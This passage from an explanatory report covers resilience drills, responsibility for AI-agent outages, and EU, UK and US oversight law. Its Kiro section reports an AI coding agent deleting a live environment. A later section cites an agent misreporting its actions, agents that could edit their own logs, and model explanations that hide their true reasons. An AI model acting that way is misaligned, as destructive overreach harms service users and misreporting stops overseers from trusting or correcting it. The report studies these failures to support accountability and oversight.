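| Give both systems unusual data | Finds it, if the data includes duplicate codes | Misses it | Misses it |
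| Operate by hand and then restart | Finds the low manual capacity | Finds that brokers cannot resend orders | Misses it |

After the 2020 failure, the Tokyo Stock Exchange corrected the setting within days. It planned switchover drills by January 2021 and regular exercises in which brokers would practise resuming trading after a restart. Japan Exchange Group also planned to build an emergency halt that did not depend on the shared storage.

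Drills can do harm. The Hong Kong collision happened during a test, and the lack of passengers and the time of day limited the consequences. Engineers should first switch to the standby in a simulator and check its data, then test with real trains, using another method to keep them apart. EMSD let tests with moving trains resume only after MTR had finished its remedial work and the department had inspected the system.

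A backup designed to work differently from the main system, such as one that uses a simpler method or a program written by another team, protects against bugs that a switchover drill would miss. NATS has backups with different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It says the main obstacle to doing this elsewhere is the cost of developing, integrating and approving a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that had such a backup for flight plans. The CAA's panel asked NATS to review its policy and explain which systems have backups with different software.

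Two teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification. In the British case the specification was correct but the programmers missed part of it, so a second team might well have implemented it correctly. A simpler backup that processed only plans with no unusual features, and passed the rest to staff, could be cheaper. If it could handle 95 percent of 800 plans an hour, staff would have 40 to enter, within the nominal limit of 60.

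Timed manual exercises measure how long stored data stays usable in practice. Before the 2023 failure, NATS staff had different ideas about how long the nominal four hours of stored data would last, and some expected to restrict flights only towards the end. The restrictions actually began after about two and a half hours. An exercise with realistic changes to routes and departure times would have shown that they would be needed that early.

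The exercise should also begin without warning, preferably on a holiday. When NATS's system failed in August 2023, the engineer qualified to carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours to call the manufacturer, which found a solution within about half an hour. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the failure, and the telephone system could not cope with the number of people. AWS's engineers also had no practised way to clear their backlog in October 2025.

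The CAA's panel recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole aviation industry, and noted that a report on a NATS failure in 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning. Such exercises are expensive, which tempts organisers to keep them short. Three hours after the failure, NATS was still allowing 360 flights an hour, and it reached the limit of 30 only after four and a half hours. An exercise that ended after three hours would therefore have overstated the number of flights the fallback could handle by a factor of 12.

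## Establishing who is responsible after a failure

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the 13-hour interruption followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon blamed user error. Both explanations can be true, but different people are responsible under each.

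### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the service ran in. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

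Amazon replied that a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) had caused the outage, and that this could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The company added, in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

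| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the deletion? | The agent | Its public statement does not say | No |
| Why did nothing block it? | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | The engineer's role was too broad | No |
| Did a second AI-related outage affect AWS? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the last question, a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Otherwise, the two sides mostly disagree about which condition to call the cause. If both accounts are accurate, either a different choice by the agent or a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the outage.

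The probabilities of the two conditions also multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that one role in 50 mistakenly allows its holder to delete a live system. An engineer working by hand chooses to delete the system in one repair in 10,000, and an agent does so in one in 1,000. Engineers then cause such an outage once in 500,000 repairs and agents once in 50,000. Correcting every role would prevent all of these outages, so Amazon has good reason to stress permissions. Until then, the agent is ten times as likely to cause one. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish any rates.

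The difference hardly matters to Cost Explorer's customers, because the engineer, the role and the agent were all Amazon's. It matters more to companies that buy Kiro, because if a similar outage at one of them counts as user error, the buyer is responsible, not Amazon.

### Whether anyone had enough control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more general problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could know what it would do and control it. A machine that learns can behave in ways its maker could not predict and its operator could not prevent. Blaming either would be unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

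The Kiro outage is a weak example of this gap. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose deletion that day, but somebody could have prevented it just by checking whether the role allowed deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

A real gap in responsibility is more likely when every operator took reasonable care, but two companies' agents reacted to each other or several individually harmless permissions combined into a dangerous one. A court may still be able to order compensation, because some laws make a company pay for harm without proof that it did anything wrong. Compensation helps the victim but does not establish who should have acted differently.

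### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the operator closest to an accident, even if that operator had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

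One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the operators' control panel seemed to show it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Amazon's phrase "user error" also draws attention to the engineer, the person closest to the failure. The engineer had some control and could presumably have read the agent's plan before letting it act. But Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If nobody had told the engineer what the role allowed, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever managed access. Amazon responded with mandatory peer review and staff training, which suggests that it saw causes beyond one person's carelessness. There is no public evidence that Amazon punished the engineer,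 so it is unclear whether the engineer took the blame.

A later incident at Amazon's online shop fits Elish's account better. Amazon said in March 2026 that an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Somebody should have updated the page, but Amazon called this user error too, while admitting that its systems had let the error spread too far.

### Duties assigned before the failure

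The philosopher Deborah Johnson gives a practical reply to Matthias's argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to divide responsibility for a technology. A company can assign duties to designers, operators and owners before it switches a system on. After a failure, investigators can then ask who neglected a duty, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the system would do.

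The table applies this to Kiro. The duties are reasonable ones for such a system, not Amazon's own list.

| Who | Duty | What the public accounts say |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's designers | Make the agent ask before destructive actions | It asks by default |
| Whoever manages access | Grant only the permissions the task needs | The role was too broad |
| The engineer | Check the plan before allowing it | Engineers let the agent work without intervening |
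| The owner of Cost Explorer | Require a second approval and practise restoring the service | Nobody else had to approve, and the outage lasted 13 hours |
| Senior managers | Introduce safeguards before encouraging wide use | Amazon wanted 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding every week |

Britain already has a similar system for banks, which must name senior managers for their main functions. Regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a 2018 change of computer systems that left many customers unable to use their accounts. The regulator held him responsible for poor supervision of a supplier, even though the supplier ran the technology.

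Even with a long list of duties, everyone may still be able to claim that someone else was responsible for a failure. Making the service's owner responsible for anything the list omits would reduce this risk. People also need the power to carry out their duties. If a company makes an engineer responsible for stopping an agent that can delete a database in two seconds, the engineer can be blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

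### The record an investigator needs

None of these theories can settle a case without the facts. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem on the Kiro outage. The company has not published it, though it did publish a report with a detailed timeline of the October 2025 outage. An investigator would need at least six kinds of information.

| Information | Where to get it | What it would settle about Kiro |
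|---|---|---|
| What the agent observed | Copies of the alerts, files and command results it received | Whether it had evidence that the environment was in use |
| Options it considered | The plan it wrote before acting | Whether it had identified a smaller repair |
| Permission it used | The access system's log, including who granted the role | Whether it needed the excess permission to delete |
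| Version running | The model, instructions, tools and settings at the time | Whether confirmations were switched on |
| Who could have intervened | Approval requests, staff rotas and lists of who had a stop command | Whether anyone had a real chance to prevent the deletion |
| When each event happened | Timestamps from synchronised clocks | How long people had between the plan and the deletion |

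Staff rotas matter because they can show whether a supervisor who had the authority to intervene also had the time. Companies do not always release this kind of information. For example, Waymo declined at a San Francisco hearing to say how many cars each remote assistant covered.

Keeping the exact version lets investigators repeat the situation in a test system. They need to repeat it many times, because the same model can make a different choice each time. If the agent chose to delete the system in 40 of 100 repeats, it would clearly have a dangerous tendency. Finding no deletions would be less conclusive, because an agent with a 1 percent chance of deleting the system each time has a 37 percent chance of never doing so in 100 repeats.

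Investigators also need every version of the written reports. Before a meeting about outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, so the deletion may have corrected a mistake, but it may also have removed something embarrassing. Outsiders could tell which if the file recorded who made the change and why.

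### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's own account of why it acted is the easiest explanation to get, but it may be inaccurate even when it sounds convincing. The model writes it afterwards from the text it still has, and cannot replay the calculation that produced its choice. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations by giving models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

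An agent may also misreport its actions, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra. If an agent can edit the log of its own work, its mistakes and deliberate omissions may leave no trace.

Systems separate from the agent should therefore log its actions, using accounts the agent cannot control. Suppose an agent reports that it deleted a test environment at 14:02, but the access system recorded a deletion in the live environment at that time, under the engineer's role. The investigator should rely on the access system's record, because that system logged the request as it happened and had no part in choosing the action.

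External logs can show which command an agent sent, but rarely why. A badly designed log can also mislead investigators by showing a command as carried out when it was only sent, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. The plan an agent writes before acting can help explain its choice, because it was written before anyone knew that something would go wrong. Investigators should treat the plan as a lead and check it against repeated tests.

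### Where EU law requires human oversight

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), drawing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet to be in this class. The system must be a safety component, it must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that supply electricity, heating, gas or water, and the government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

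The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Software that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic qualifies, but software that only analyses the flow does not. Signals like Surtrac's would therefore probably be high-risk if a designated operator ran them in a European city, while advice like Green Light's probably would not. A fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre also qualifies, but a program that predicts network load does not. An agent like Kiro that repairs a billing tool would normally fall outside the category, however much authority it has.

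The boundary between high-risk and other AI systems is least clear for electricity. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability. But the Commission says a system that detects such anomalies for an operator to check lacks a direct safety function. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, software can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if nobody designed it for safety. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

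For a high-risk system, the supplier must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign supervisors with the training and authority to do so. The system must log events automatically, and the organisation must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

An amending law has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installed adaptive signals in 2026 could therefore run them for several years before the oversight duty applied.

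### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. It now clearly covers software and AI, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith reports that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and that it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Baird (2026) found in September that only three countries had finished and twelve more had draft laws. Where a country has not passed its law, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone.

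The directive makes it easier for people to prove a claim involving a complex system. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, claimants can get access to evidence, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link unless the company disproves it. For example, a court can presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. Software companies therefore have a financial reason to keep good logs.

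However, under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data that people use only for work do not count, and neither do purely financial losses, such as a missed sale. A business that could not open Cost Explorer for 13 hours would get nothing under the directive. It might have a claim in contract or negligence, which the directive leaves to national law.

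### Banks that share a cloud provider

Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank must record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems in a controlled way, and the detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out. A bank that made a change without a second approval, as happened in the Kiro case, could therefore be breaking the law. The bank also remains responsible for its duties when it buys a service from another company.

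DORA also addresses the risk that one supplier's failure will disrupt many banks at once. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent, or roughly 980, came from failures at outside suppliers. One supplier's failure can lead to many of these reports. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

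In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 technology suppliers they consider critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities used registers of financial firms' contracts and considered how hard each supplier would be to replace. According to PwC Legal, the list includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

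The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They can impose penalty payments on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection, but they cannot directly force suppliers to follow recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using the service, which is hard if the banks have no alternative supplier. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies.

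### British and American rules

Britain began overseeing its own list of critical suppliers in July 2026, starting with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Five more companies brought the total to nine in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The Bank of England stresses in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) that banks are still responsible for managing their suppliers.

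None of the first four providers Britain designated has AI as its main business. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* says that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate some AI companies as banks use more AI. Britain has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and its 1987 product liability law leaves it uncertain whether software on its own counts as a product. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to share incident reports and coordinate inspections, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

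American law is more fragmented. A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Companies that provide services to banks must tell affected banks as soon as possible about a serious disruption likely to last four hours or more, and federal regulators can examine these companies. Brokers have a separate duty to control their trading systems. Claims over defective products fall mainly under state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

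For physical infrastructure, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control equipment such as pumps and switches. The guidance advises operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where there is a good case for it, test it, keep people overseeing it, and make sure it can fail safely. It creates no legal duties, but a court could consider it when deciding whether an operator had taken reasonable care.

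### A payment service goes down

Suppose a German bank runs a payment service on a cloud provider's servers and uses an AI agent from a software company to repair it. At 09:00 on Tuesday 15 December 2026, the agent misdiagnoses a delay and deletes the service's settings, using a role with overly broad permissions. For five hours, 200,000 customers cannot make payments.

Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds. This one passes the thresholds of 100,000 customers and two hours of downtime. If staff notice the failure at 09:10 and class it as major at 11:30, the bank has these deadlines:

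| Report to the supervisor | Rule | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| First notification | Four hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Tuesday, 15:30 |
| Progress report | 72 hours after the first notification | Friday 18 December, 15:30 |
| Final report, with the root cause | One month after the progress report | 18 January 2027 |

The later deadlines apply if the bank sends each report at the last moment. The bank must also tell its customers promptly if the failure affects their financial interests. A month may be long enough to find the deleted settings in a log but too short to establish why the agent deleted them, particularly if the software company has already replaced the model.

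| Party | Who it must tell | What it may have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its supervisor and affected customers | Charges and interest on payments it accepted but did not make, and penalties for poor control of changes |
| Cloud provider | The bank, as their contract requires, and the authorities if its own service had a serious failure | A breach of its contract, but probably nothing if it only carried out a valid command |
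| Agent's supplier | The bank, as their contract requires | The bank's losses, up to any limit in the contract, and injury or damage to individuals if the agent was defective |

The AI Act adds little here, even after December 2027, because payments are not on its list of critical infrastructure and the agent does not protect anything from physical harm. The Product Liability Directive is also unlikely to help, because the bank is a company and most customers lost only time or money. How much the bank can recover from the supplier depends mainly on their contract.

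Several questions would remain open. If the agent reached the market in October, the old product liability law applies. A substantial update after 8 December could make it a new product, but courts have yet to decide how large that update must be. Courts would also have to decide whether an agent is defective if it deletes live settings that its role allows it to delete. The supplier could reply that the bank had switched off the confirmation step.

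Customers' rights are uncertain too. The rules on failed payments cover orders the bank has received, so a customer who could not place an order may have to rely on general contract law. It is also unclear how an independent person can approve a repair that an agent has to make within seconds. A supervisor might accept advance approval for a narrow type of repair, but deleting all the settings of a live payment service would be hard to describe as narrow.

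If the cloud provider also sold the agent, as Amazon does with Kiro, it would hold much of the evidence about a failure it might have to pay for. Before buying the agent, a bank can require that the logs go to storage the provider cannot alter and that the provider keep each version of the agent long enough for an outside investigator to test it.
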